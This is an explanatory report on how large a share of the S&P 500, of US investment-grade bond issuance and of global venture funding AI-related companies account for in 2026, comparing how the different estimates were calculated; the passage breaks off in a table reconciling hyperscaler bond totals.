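# How much of the stock, bond and venture markets depends on AI companies

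## What is being measured, and which companies are involved

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), or supply the chips, buildings and electricity for it, now account for a large share of the US stock market, new US corporate borrowing and global venture capital. Bianco (2026) calculates in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 11 October 2026. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates that borrowing tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that US non-financial companies issued in 2026 through late October, up from less than 6% in 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. AI start-ups took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding in the third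 quarter of 2026, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026).

AI shares fell sharply in the weeks after Bianco's calculation, so the stock-market figure in particular belongs to its date.

### The three markets

The S&P 500 weights each of its roughly 500 companies by market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. In an index of three companies worth $60bn, $30bn and $10bn, the largest has a weight of 60%. If its share price doubles and the other two don't change, its weight rises to 75%, although nobody has put new money into the index. An equal-weight index removes this effect. Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping U.S. equity markets* describes the equal-weight version of the S&P 500, which holds the same companies and resets each of them to about 0.2% of the total every quarter. In that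 version, 41 companies would make up about 8% of the index instead of nearly half.

Index funds follow the capitalisation-weighted version because they aim to match a benchmark's return. A saver with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund on 11 October therefore had about $487 in Bianco's 41 companies, whatever their view of AI. Pension funds and insurers hold many of the same shares, partly through index funds.

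A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will fail to pay. Bonds graded BBB-minus (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher are investment grade, meaning that the agencies judge a default relatively unlikely. Bonds with lower grades are called high yield. An investment-grade bond index is a list of the bonds that meet one provider's rules, normally weighted by the market value of what the borrower still owes on each. A company's weight in a bond index therefore grows when it borrows more, whereas its weight in a stock index grows when investors value the company more highly. Jackson and Liu (2026) point out in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that the rules of the standard Bloomberg index of US corporate bonds exclude some of the privately placed debt that pays for data centres.

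The natural buyers of these bonds are pension funds and insurers, which owe payments decades ahead and want an income to match. Jackson and Liu, who work for the asset manager J.P. Morgan, give the extreme case of Alphabet, Google's parent, which sold £1bn of 100-year bonds in February 2026. Demand was nearly ten times the amount on offer, with pension funds and insurers at its core. For taking the risk, buyers ask for a credit spread, the extra yield that a bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity. At the end of November 2026 the spread on investment-grade bonds was a little under 0.8 percentage points, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages such bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold the debt of the companies concerned.

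Venture funding is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for new shares. Companies raise it in rounds, often a year or more apart, and agree on a price with investors in each round. If they agree that a company is worth $90bn before the investment and investors put in $10bn, those investors own 10% of a company valued at $100bn. Data providers count the $10bn as venture funding, not the $100bn valuation. No public market sets a price between rounds, so a valuation can stay unchanged while the shares of similar listed companies rise or fall by a third.

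Venture funds, which pool money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, are the traditional investors. In AI, large companies have joined them, investing much larger sums. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has raised more than $170bn by selling shares, including $50bn from Amazon and $30bn from the chip maker Nvidia, according to the research page *The economics of the AI boom*. Sums this large dominate any total that includes them. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9bn of venture funding worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and found that billions went into a small number of AI rounds, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The industry calls a very large fundraising a mega-round, though data providers set different thresholds.

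### The companies and what they sell to one another

Behind AI software stands a good deal of heavy construction, and the companies involved form a supply chain.

| Group | Examples | What it sells | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD | Processors that train and run AI models, and the chips that connect them | Hyperscalers, specialised AI cloud firms, AI laboratories |
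| Hyperscalers (the largest operators of cloud data centres) | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Computing power, and AI products of their own | AI laboratories, other businesses, consumers |
| Data-centre developers | Property and infrastructure companies, joint ventures | Finished buildings with power and cooling, on long leases | Hyperscalers, specialised AI cloud firms |
| Specialised AI cloud firms | CoreWeave | Computing power for AI work | AI laboratories, hyperscalers |
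| AI laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic | AI models, by subscription or by amount of use | Businesses, consumers |
| Power and equipment suppliers | Electric utilities, makers of cooling and electrical gear | Electricity, machinery, grid connections | Developers, hyperscalers |

OpenAI has promised its suppliers roughly $1.15tn over about ten years, according to *The economics of the AI boom*. Broadcom is due the most, about $350bn, followed by Oracle with $300bn and Microsoft with $250bn, while Amazon, AMD and Nvidia share the rest. Oracle and Microsoft need data centres to do this work. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb in its estimates, that a quarter of the cost of a new data centre goes on the physical structure and three quarters on the servers and other equipment inside it. About $3bn of a $4bn project therefore goes on equipment, which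 is how spending by hyperscalers turns so quickly into revenue for chip makers. The remaining $1bn goes to companies that few people would think of as AI companies. Capital Group mentions steel, concrete, plumbing, ventilation and electrical equipment, some of it on back order for years.

A hyperscaler can build a data centre itself and record the cost as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), or it can rent one. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, describes one rental arrangement. Several investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only business is to own the data centre and borrow against it. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. The rent pays the lenders, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.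 Much AI borrowing is therefore in the name of a company that most investors have never heard of, even where the debt's safety depends on a promise from Meta or Oracle.

The groups overlap. Alphabet designs AI chips, runs one of the largest clouds and trains its own models. Meta uses most of its computing power itself. A supplier may also invest in a customer, or guarantee its debt, and the customer then buys from the supplier. The European Central Bank warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that this circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

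No official list of AI companies exists, so anyone measuring the sector has to draw one up. Such lists, called AI baskets, differ considerably. Bianco's follows a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The Federal Reserve sorts debt by whether it relates to advanced computing, but its count of long-term commitments covers seven companies, the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia and Broadcom. The short paper by Aldasoro and colleagues uses "AI firms" to mean the five hyperscalers when it discusses corporate debt, but every company that the data provider PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology when it discusses private loans. A stock-market basket also counts the whole of each company, so Amazon's weight includes its warehouses and its online shop.

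### Stocks and flows

Most of the confusion over these figures comes from mixing up stocks and flows, rather than from the choice of companies. Economists call an amount that exists at one moment a stock, and an amount that moves over a period a flow. ("Stock" here does not mean shares.) The debt that companies owe today, usually called outstanding debt, is a stock. What they borrow during a year is a flow, which bond investors call issuance.

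Suppose that companies owe $1,000bn in bonds on 1 January and that AI companies owe $50bn of it, or 5%. Over the year companies issue $200bn of new bonds, of which AI companies issue $60bn, or 30%. Other companies repay $100bn of old bonds. On 31 December the total is $1,100bn and AI companies owe $110bn, or 10%. A report that AI makes up 30% of the bond market and a report that it makes up 10% could both use correct data, but only the 10% figure reflects what bond investors hold. If the next year goes the same way, AI companies' share of outstanding debt rises to about 14%. It keeps climbing towards 30% for as long as they account for 30% of new issues, but takes many years to get close.

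The real figures show a similar gap. The Federal Reserve's 31% is a share of issuance. Jackson and Liu estimated in August 2026 that hyperscalers could approach 10% of the whole US investment-grade market by 2030. Their figure is a share of outstanding debt, covers a narrower group of companies, and is a forecast for several years ahead. Lichtenberg gives two dollar amounts from the Federal Reserve, more than $680bn of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 as of October and more than $1.1tn of public debt outstanding. Adding them would count many bonds twice, since companies still owe most of what they issued this year. Together, the two amounts suggest that much of the debt is less than a year old.

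Issuance is also a gross figure, meaning that repayments are not subtracted. Brill reports a net increase of $365bn in the hyperscalers' debt between the end of 2024 and late 2026. Net figures are better for measuring how much more a company owes, and issuance is better for measuring how much new debt investors have had to buy.

Of the three headline shares, only Bianco's measures what companies were worth on one day. It can change by several percentage points in a month without anyone raising or repaying a dollar. The cash that listed companies raise by selling new shares is a separate and usually far smaller number. The other two shares measure money raised over a period, which for venture capital is a single quarter. Most private start-ups raised no money between July and September, so the venture figure doesn't show that AI companies make up two thirds of the value of all private start-ups.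 Bond funds still hold what they bought in earlier years, when AI companies borrowed little, and venture funds still hold the start-ups they backed before the boom, so the percentages also don't show that venture capital depends on AI twice as heavily as the bond market does.

### From cash flow to borrowing

In 2023 and 2024 the hyperscalers paid for data centres mainly out of the cash from their existing businesses, and in 2024 they issued only $17bn of bonds, by Jackson and Liu's count. Their spending then outgrew that cash. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that debt suited them better than selling new shares, because AI valuations were volatile and new shares dilute the existing owners, while long-term debt spreads the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money. Hyperscaler bond sales rose to $109bn in 2025, most of it in the second half of the year, and to $194bn in the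 first six months of 2026. Amazon borrowed the most in 2026, with $63bn of bonds in dollars and about $36bn in other currencies by Brill's count in late November, and Microsoft was the only one of the five to issue none. Other companies borrowed more too, and the Federal Reserve's wider measure of debt for advanced computing went from $130bn in 2023 to more than $680bn in 2026 by October. Loans from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies without a bank or a public bond sale, also grew. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI-related companies owed over $200bn on such loans in January 2026, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. By 26 November 2026 the financing had spread so widely that the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

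## Measuring AI companies' share of the stock market

Calculating a figure like Bianco's means choosing a basket of AI companies and adding up their weights in the index on a single date. According to US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026), on 7 May 2026 Nvidia made up 7.78% of the index, Apple 6.41%, Microsoft 4.59%, Amazon 4.36%, and Alphabet's two classes of shares 3.73% and 3.46%. A basket of these five companies made up 30.33% of the index.

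Alphabet has two share classes listed on separate lines, and leaving out the second lowers the total by three and a half percentage points. The official weights count only a company's float, the shares that outside investors can trade, so a founder's large stake lowers the company's weight. US500 describes its figures as float-adjusted, but Amazon and Alphabet have larger weights in its table than in funds that track the index, so the site may be counting all shares.

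AI's share of the S&P 500 also rises when an AI company joins the index, even if no share price moves. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, joined in early 2026 with a weight of 0.17%, according to Equibles' *S&P 500* (2026). Much larger companies may follow, which would raise the share by more. In *It's a Concentrated World* (2026), Carlson expects SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to join eventually, and SpaceX alone had a market capitalisation of $1.9tn in August 2026.

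These are small matters beside the choice of companies.

### The main estimates and their baskets

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-linked companies grew from about 25% of the S&P 500 in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to about 45% in April 2026, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration*. The bank gave the same 45% estimate in February, when it launched a version of the index without AI companies.

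*Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026) names every company on the list that Bianco adapted. At the start of 2026, the list had 28 "direct AI" companies, eight utilities and six makers of capital equipment. The direct group includes Nvidia and Microsoft, but also Apple, Tesla, Uber, IBM and the computer maker HP. It leaves out Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose machines make chips, and the storage companies SanDisk and Western Digital, although *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026* (2026) counts all four as AI infrastructure. A reader could argue for adding or removing a dozen companies.

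The widest count comes from the broker-comparison site BestBrokers. Compare the Cloud's *AI-Linked Companies Now Account for 62% of S&P 500 Market Cap* (2026) reports that BestBrokers sorted the whole S&P 500 by role in the AI supply chain and placed 218 companies in the AI economy, up from 38 in 2024. American business did not change that much in two years, so most of the increase must come from existing companies that now have some connection to AI. If BestBrokers keeps adding such companies, the group will keep growing whatever happens to share prices.

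| Source | Basket | Date | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in investingLive | AI-linked companies | Late 2022 | About 25% |
| Goldman Sachs, in investingLive | AI-linked companies | April 2026 | About 45% |
| Cembalest | 28 direct AI companies | December 2025 | 50% |
| Bianco | 29 direct AI companies, 8 utilities, 4 equipment makers | 11 October 2026 | 48.68% |
| BestBrokers, in Compare the Cloud | 218 companies with a role in AI | July 2026 | 62.04% |

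Two rows look inconsistent. Cembalest's 28 companies had a larger share in December 2025 than Bianco's 41 had ten months later, though the lists overlap heavily. The cause is more likely to be how shares were counted than how prices moved. One calculation may have used all shares and the other only the float, which would matter for companies such as Meta, Oracle and Tesla, whose founders or chief executives own a lot of the stock. Prices don't explain the difference for at least the first part of the year, because Bianco's basket was gaining share, supplying 7.6 points of the index's 8.9% gain to the end of May (Barchart, 2026). A gap of a few points between two published figures can therefore come entirely from the method of calculation.

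Some claims are too vague to put in the table. The bank Citi said in July 2026 that more than half of the S&P 500 could be linked to AI, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). That could mean more than half of the index's value or more than half of its companies, and "linked" could be read very broadly. Lists of AI companies can also differ within one bank. Cembalest's team at J.P. Morgan uses 42 companies, while J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026) follows the AI supply chain through five baskets with a total of 148 companies.

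### How the list changes the answer

Cembalest's table of returns, dated 22 December 2025, gives enough detail to calculate the weight of each part of the list in the S&P 500. The returns imply that, of $100 invested in the index in November 2022, about $33 was in the 42 AI companies. Those companies gained 190%, turning the $33 into $96. The other $67 gained 26% and became $84. By December 2025 the AI companies therefore made up $96 of $180, or 53%.

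Measured the same way, the eight utilities and six equipment makers together make up less than 2% of the index, so leaving them out hardly changes the total. People find these companies the strangest on the list, since a power company doesn't seem to belong in an AI basket.

Apple designs its own chips and has put AI features into its phones, so most lists of AI companies include it. *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) finds that those features have not generated much excitement among users, and it treats Apple as a company to watch rather than one of the ten largest AI companies. Removing Apple lowers AI companies' share of the market by more than six percentage points. Removing Tesla as well lowers it by at most another three and a half, because Tesla's weight was smaller than that of Alphabet's second share class.

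The narrowest reasonable basket contains only chip makers and hyperscalers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet made up 23.9% of the S&P 500, based on US500's May weights. Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Intel averaged another 4.6% over the first months of 2026, according to *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026*. Meta and Oracle each weighed less than 3.5%, as did Tesla.

| Basket | Approximate share of the S&P 500 |
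|---|---|
| Cembalest's full list of 42 | 53% |
| Without utilities and equipment makers | 51% |
| Also without Apple | 45% |
| Also without Tesla | 41% to 45% |
| Chip makers and hyperscalers only | 29% to 36% |

The last three rows are rough because the weights come from dates about five months apart. Still, changing the list of AI companies changes their share of the index by about 20 points, from a third to more than half, and BestBrokers' list would add another ten points. Goldman's 45% and Bianco's 48.68% differ by much less, under four points.

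Which row to use depends on the question. To estimate how much of an index fund would suffer directly if data-centre spending stopped, it makes sense to count the chip makers and hyperscalers, and perhaps the equipment makers. For a question about enthusiasm for AI in general, Tesla probably belongs on the list, because its price depends on hopes for self-driving cars and robots.

### After the November sell-off

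Bianco's calculation came five days after the S&P 500's record high of 6 October 2026, so it is close to a peak figure. Later estimates are poor. On 13 November, Scott (2026), in *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500*, put the share at "nearly 50%" without listing the stocks or giving a date or source for the figure. Scott also noted that Nvidia had fallen by more than a quarter in a month, so the 50% may date from October.

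The size of the index's fall helps narrow the range. *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the index's companies were worth roughly $70tn at the peak, lost about $8tn by 20 November and regained about $3tn on 23 November. At 48.68% of the index, Bianco's companies would have been worth about $34tn at the peak. If they had borne the whole loss, their share would have fallen to 42% by 20 November ($26tn of $62tn). If they had also made the whole gain, it would have recovered to 45% on 23 November ($29tn of $65tn). If every company had fallen by the same percentage, the share would still have been 48.68%.

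The share on 23 November was therefore probably between 45% and 49%. It could have been lower only if other companies had gained value while AI companies fell. A loss of $8tn does not necessarily end the concentration, because the market's total value shrinks along with the AI companies. For the share to drop from 49% to 30% with other companies unchanged, AI companies would have to lose more than half of their value.

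### The ten largest companies

Newspapers often report the combined weight of the ten largest companies as though it measured AI's share of the market. Its one advantage is that nobody has to decide what an AI company is. *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026) puts the figure at about 40% in June 2026, up from 17% in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez also gives 40%, for late November, and describes eight of the ten as technology companies.

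The ten largest companies' share of the market includes two companies that aren't AI companies and leaves out AMD, Micron and many other AI companies that are too small to make the top ten. The first error raises the figure and the second lowers it, and the result is close enough to the estimates of AI companies' share that people can confuse the two.

Published top-ten figures also differ. In mid-2026, Chase (2026) put the top ten's share of the S&P 500 at roughly 38%, while Equibles' *SPY · Spdr S&P 500 ETF Trust ETF* (2026) listed 36.42% for the ten largest holdings of a fund that tracks the index. Part of the difference arises because the fund lists Alphabet's two share classes as separate holdings, so its ten largest holdings belong to nine companies.

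### Weighting companies by their AI revenue

An analyst can count only the part of each business that comes from AI, rather than the whole company. Visible Alpha, a data company owned by S&P Global, does this for 58 listed US companies in its AI Monitor. According to Otto, Visible Alpha collects the spreadsheets in which bank analysts forecast each company's sales and picks out the lines that AI is driving. For Amazon, it uses the forecasts for AWS, the company's cloud division, and leaves out the online shop. For some smaller companies, it counts all revenue.

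By this measure AI revenue was $468bn in 2023, and analysts expect it to reach $1.354tn in 2026. The ten largest companies account for 78% of it. Visible Alpha uses these revenues to weight companies against one another. It does not convert them into a share of the S&P 500, but doing so would be simple. A company with a 4% weight in the index and a quarter of its revenue from AI would count as 1%. Since most of the largest companies sell much besides AI, the total would be well below 45%.

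Otto acknowledges the method's main weakness, which is that companies rarely report AI revenue separately, and AI is so mixed up with ordinary products that the chosen lines only approximate it. A cloud division, for example, also rents out computers for payroll systems and online shops. Adding revenues along a supply chain counts some money twice, because OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft pays Nvidia for the chips. Revenue is also a poor guide to what investors are paying for. If a cloud division earns higher profits than the rest of a company, or if investors expect it to grow much faster, it accounts for a larger part of the share price than of the revenue.

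It is useful to have both measures, because counting whole companies overstates how much AI business is in the index, and weighting them by AI revenue probably understates how much of the index's price depends on AI.

### How much of the market's gain came from AI

A company's contribution to an index's return is roughly its weight multiplied by its own return. A company with a 10% weight that rises by 20% adds two percentage points. A company with a small weight can contribute a lot if its shares rise far enough. Intel averaged 0.39% of the S&P 500 in the first months of 2026, but its shares rose 156% and added 0.47 points to the index's return. Microsoft, with more than ten times Intel's weight, reduced the return by nearly one point.

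Some companies' contributions can also add up to more than the index's total gain. *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026* finds that the 20 largest contributors added 6.5 percentage points when the index was up 5.7%, because other companies pulled it down. Saying that these 20 companies produced 114% of the index's gain would be accurate but not very informative.

Goldman Sachs' index without AI offers a cleaner comparison. The bank built it with S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the S&P 500, and sells it to clients who want less exposure to AI. Over the three years to February 2026, the S&P 500 rose 76% and the version without AI rose 32%, according to Axios' *Goldman Sachs launches AI-free index* (2026).

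AI companies supplied a little over two thirds of the index's 76% gain, based on Goldman's estimate that they made up about 25% of the index at the start. Of every $100 invested in the index, $75 was in other companies and grew by 32% to $99. The whole $100 grew to $176, so the $25 in AI companies must have grown to $77, a gain of $52. Subtracting 32% from 76% would credit AI with only 44 points, because 32% is what investors would have earned with all their money in the other companies. AI companies ended with 44% of the total, very close to the 45% that Goldman reports, which suggests that its figures are consistent.

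Other calculations give similar results over longer periods. Cembalest attributes 78% of the S&P 500's price gain between November 2022 and December 2025 to the 42 companies on the list. Bianco, whose calculation continues to the end of May 2026, attributes 70% of the growth in market capitalisation to 41 companies. For 2025 alone, Goldman attributes a smaller share of the return, 53%, to the ten largest companies, according to Fortune (2026).

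The choice of basket affects AI companies' share of market returns even more than their share of market value, because returns have varied widely among AI companies. Vanguard (2026) found that AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100% in the first half of 2026, while the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) lost 1%. The press calls both groups "AI stocks". Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* cites a basket of 48 companies that benefit from AI spending, mostly makers of chips, hardware and heavy equipment, along with utilities and metals companies. Excluding the hyperscalers, this basket supplied 42% of recent market returns.

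Profits have also grown quickly, although less than share prices. Cembalest finds that the 42 companies' earnings rose 153% between November 2022 and December 2025, against 19% for the rest of the index, and that they supplied 66% of all earnings growth. These figures imply that the companies' share of the index's earnings rose from about a fifth to about a third, while they made up a little over half of its value. Investors were therefore paying much more for each dollar of AI companies' current profit than for a dollar of other companies' profit, which makes sense only if AI companies' profits keep growing faster.

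In 2026, analysts expected earnings to grow by about 70% at the companies that benefit most directly from AI spending, 22% across the index as a whole, and more than 10% in the rest of the index (BNY, 2026).

Estimates of AI companies' share change when analysts revise the list of companies or what they measure. The September 2025 version of Cembalest's table gave AI companies 75% of returns, 80% of earnings growth and 90% of growth in capital spending, according to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*. In the January 2026 version, the earnings figure was 66% and the spending figure was 71%. The later table combines capital spending with research and development, which accounts for at least some of the difference. It also includes one fewer direct AI company and more equipment makers. Quoting the two sets of figures side by side would suggest that AI's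 importance to profits had fallen sharply during a boom.

### Checking a claim about 142%

Cryptocurrency news sites have repeated a more dramatic claim, that the S&P 500 gained 142% from May 2024 with AI companies and only 16% without them. Readers can check the first number without a list of AI companies, because the level of the index is public.

The S&P 500 rose from a close of 5,487.03 on 18 June 2024 (Rowe, *Nvidia is carrying the S&P 500 like no company since possibly IBM*, 2024) to 7,109.14 on 20 April 2026 (Invezz, *JPMorgan lifts S&P 500 target to 7,600*, 2026), a gain of just under 30% in 22 months. A gain of 142% would have taken the index to about 13,300. Including dividends and starting a few weeks earlier would raise the 30% somewhat, but to nowhere near 142%.

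Individual companies' returns provide a second test. Because the index is weighted by size, a 142% gain would have required the largest companies to gain around that much, or others to make up the difference. In the two years to late May 2026, Nvidia, the largest, gained 102%, and Microsoft lost 1%. *The Math That Should Terrify Index Investors* (South, 2026) gives these figures and also contains the probable origin of the claim. It quotes a podcast host who said that the S&P 500 had returned 42% over 22 months and would have returned about 16% without AI companies. The 42% seems to have become 142%, perhaps through a typing error or because somebody read a chart that starts at 100 and ends at 142 as a gain of 142%.

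The 42% is plausible, since a large fund that tracks the index returned 41% over the two years to 22 May 2026. The 16% is harder to judge because the host described the excluded companies only as chip makers, storage companies and others that make AI possible, and a looser or stricter reading of "others" would change the result. Goldman's 76% and 32% are better evidence because they come from an index with fixed rules, even though Goldman had a product to sell.

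Comparing the claimed return with the index level on both dates would have caught the mistake within minutes, as would checking whether the largest companies had risen nearly as much.

### World indices, Taiwan and South Korea

A world stock fund reduces a saver's dependence on US technology less than its name suggests. The US makes up three quarters of the value of developed stock markets, according to a note of 23 November 2026 by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. If AI companies made up 45% to 49% of the US part, they accounted for roughly a third of the developed-market total, not counting any companies in Europe or Japan.

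Cembalest measured a much narrower group in December 2025: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, AMD, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines TSMC and others need to make advanced chips. Their combined value had grown from $3tn to $18tn in seven years, to about 20% of the value of developed stock markets and 16% of the world's. The 20% figure is slightly too high, because the index provider MSCI classes Taiwan as an emerging market and so leaves TSMC out of its developed-market index.

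Other global figures count whole industries instead of a list of companies. UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* reports that information technology and communication services make up 36% of the MSCI All Country World index. That total includes telephone companies and broadcasters but leaves out Amazon, which index providers classify as consumer goods, so it is probably a worse measure of AI than any of the baskets. On profits, Schwab Asset Management's *Equity Diversification in an Era of Concentration* finds that a handful of technology companies deliver more than half of the world's earnings growth.

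Emerging-market funds are also exposed to AI. Emerging-market shares did well against US shares between January 2025 and June 2026, and Cembalest traces much of that performance to TSMC and the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, all of which supply Nvidia. An investor who switched from an S&P 500 fund to an emerging-market fund to avoid AI may therefore still be invested in it.

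The effect is strongest in the suppliers' home markets. According to Carlson's figures from September 2026, the ten largest companies in South Korea make up around 80% of its stock market, twice the US figure, and two of them make up almost half. Those two are almost certainly Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan comes just below South Korea in Cembalest's ranking of countries by top-ten share. In both markets, the AI share depends more on how to count one or two very large companies than on where to cut off a long list of smaller ones. Samsung also sells phones, televisions and washing machines, so counting all of it as AI raises the same problem as counting all of Amazon, but affects the national total far more.

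However, a high top-ten share abroad often has nothing to do with AI. The US has the third-lowest share in Cembalest's ranking, above only Japan and India. The Saudi and Swiss markets are more concentrated, though neither country has a large AI industry.

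## Measuring AI companies' share of investment-grade bonds

Bond investors depend on AI companies less than shareholders do, but the gap is narrowing. In early 2026, a broad list of AI companies accounted for about 14.5% of one large index of investment-grade bonds, compared with roughly 45% of the S&P 500. The bond share is rising because AI makes up a much larger share of new borrowing than of existing bonds. The Federal Reserve puts its share of new borrowing at 31% for 2026.

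### What AI companies already owe

The most widely quoted estimate of AI companies' share of outstanding investment-grade bonds comes from J.P. Morgan. In October 2025 its analysts identified 75 companies with close ties to AI and added up their bonds in the bank's US Liquid Index, which covers investment-grade dollar bonds. These bonds totalled $1.2tn, or 14% of the index, up from 11.5% in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). US banks, previously the largest sector, made up 11.7%.

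The list covers technology companies, utilities and makers of capital goods, and the 14% share includes all their debt, whether or not it funds AI. The list includes Oracle, but also Apple and Duke Energy, an electric utility that borrows to supply homes and factories as well as data centres. These companies already made up 11.5% of the index two years before ChatGPT came out, so the increase of 2.5 points is a better guide than the full 14% to what the AI boom had added by October 2025.

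J.P. Morgan made its count just before a rush of borrowing. Nine large technology companies sold $88bn of bonds over 54 days in the last months of 2025, according to the OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026). Even so, J.P. Morgan's figure rose only from 14% to 14.5% by early 2026, according to City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026). The index was worth about $8.6tn ($1.2tn divided by 14%), so $88bn was only 1% of it, and other companies were also borrowing.

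AI companies overtook US banks in J.P. Morgan's index, but not in every index. *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026), by the asset manager Neuberger Berman, puts banking at around 21% of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index in June 2026 and technology at about 10%. Bloomberg's banking sector includes foreign banks that borrow in dollars, whereas J.P. Morgan's 11.7% is for US banks alone. Bloomberg's technology sector is also much narrower than J.P. Morgan's AI list. It excludes Duke Energy, for example, which Bloomberg counts as a utility. Neuberger Berman estimates that the five hyperscalers made up only about 3.5% of public investment-grade debt before they began borrowing for AI.

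The Federal Reserve puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1tn in October 2026. That is less than J.P. Morgan's total from a year earlier, even though AI borrowing rose sharply in between, because J.P. Morgan sorts debt by borrower and the Federal Reserve sorts it by purpose. J.P. Morgan counts an old Apple bond that paid for share buybacks, which the Federal Reserve leaves out. The Federal Reserve's total also includes bonds that little-known developers sold to build data centres, even if their ratings are too low for J.P. Morgan's index. Dividing the $1.1tn by the size of that index would therefore give a meaningless percentage.

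Another Federal Reserve figure covers all the balance-sheet debt of seven companies, the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia and Broadcom. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that this debt should pass $800bn before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says it had already passed that level by the second quarter. The later date is more credible because Lichtenberg quotes Barr's speech directly, but both accounts put the debt at around $800bn in the second half of 2026.

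### AI's share of new bonds

The Federal Reserve's figure of 31% for 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, excludes bonds from banks and other financial companies. This makes the share much higher, because banks borrow heavily in the same market. In Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, a set of charts from September 2026, Vanguard calculates that the five hyperscalers accounted for about 6% of all US investment-grade bond supply in 2025, including bonds from financial companies. The OECD compares a similar amount of borrowing with non-financial issuance only and gets up to 15%. It counts nine companies instead of five, but most of the difference comes from excluding financial companies.

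The Federal Reserve's other headline figure, the $680bn of advanced-computing debt issued by October, must include a good deal of debt that the 31% leaves out. If $680bn were 31% of the market, non-financial companies would have issued about $2.2tn of investment-grade debt in ten months. That is too much, given that all US companies together, including banks and high-yield borrowers, sold $1.9tn of bonds in the first eight months of the year, according to figures Brill cites from SIFMA, a trade association.

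樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, says that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt, but that project finance and structured credit (bonds backed by a pool of loans or leases) also contributed. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of $368bn for AI-related investment-grade bonds alone. If that were 31% of the non-financial market, the whole market would be about $1.2tn, which is believable, though EconoTimes doesn't say who made the estimate.

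Two other estimates of about 30% are for 2025. US companies sold $1.7tn of investment-grade bonds that year, and Goldman Sachs attributed about 30% of that to AI, according to *US companies sold $1.7T of investment-grade bonds in 2025* (Duguid, 2025). Christian Hantel of the asset manager Vontobel also gives about 30%, but as a share of net issuance in dollars (Quartz, 2026). Thirty per cent of $1.7tn is $510bn, more than four times what the hyperscalers borrowed, so Goldman must have used a very broad list of companies, unless its figure is also a share of net issuance. Vanguard, using one method throughout, finds that the hyperscalers' share of supply almost doubled, from 6% in 2025 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026. Comparing Goldman's 30% for 2025 with the Federal Reserve's 31% for 2026 would instead suggest that AI's share had stopped growing.

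AI companies' share of net issuance can be much higher than their share of gross issuance, because they have few old bonds to repay. Suppose companies sell $100bn of bonds, of which AI companies sell $30bn. AI companies repay $3bn of old bonds and other companies repay $43bn. Each group's debt then grows by $27bn, so AI companies account for 30% of gross issuance and 50% of net issuance.

### Reconciling the dollar totals

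| Source | Amount | Borrowers | Period | Currencies and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | $93.3bn | Five hyperscalers | 2025 | Bonds, compared with US investment-grade supply |
| Jackson and Liu | $109bn | Five hyperscalers | 2025 | Corporate bonds, currencies not specified |
| Bank of America, in Quartz | $121bn | Five hyperscalers | 2025 | US corporate bonds |
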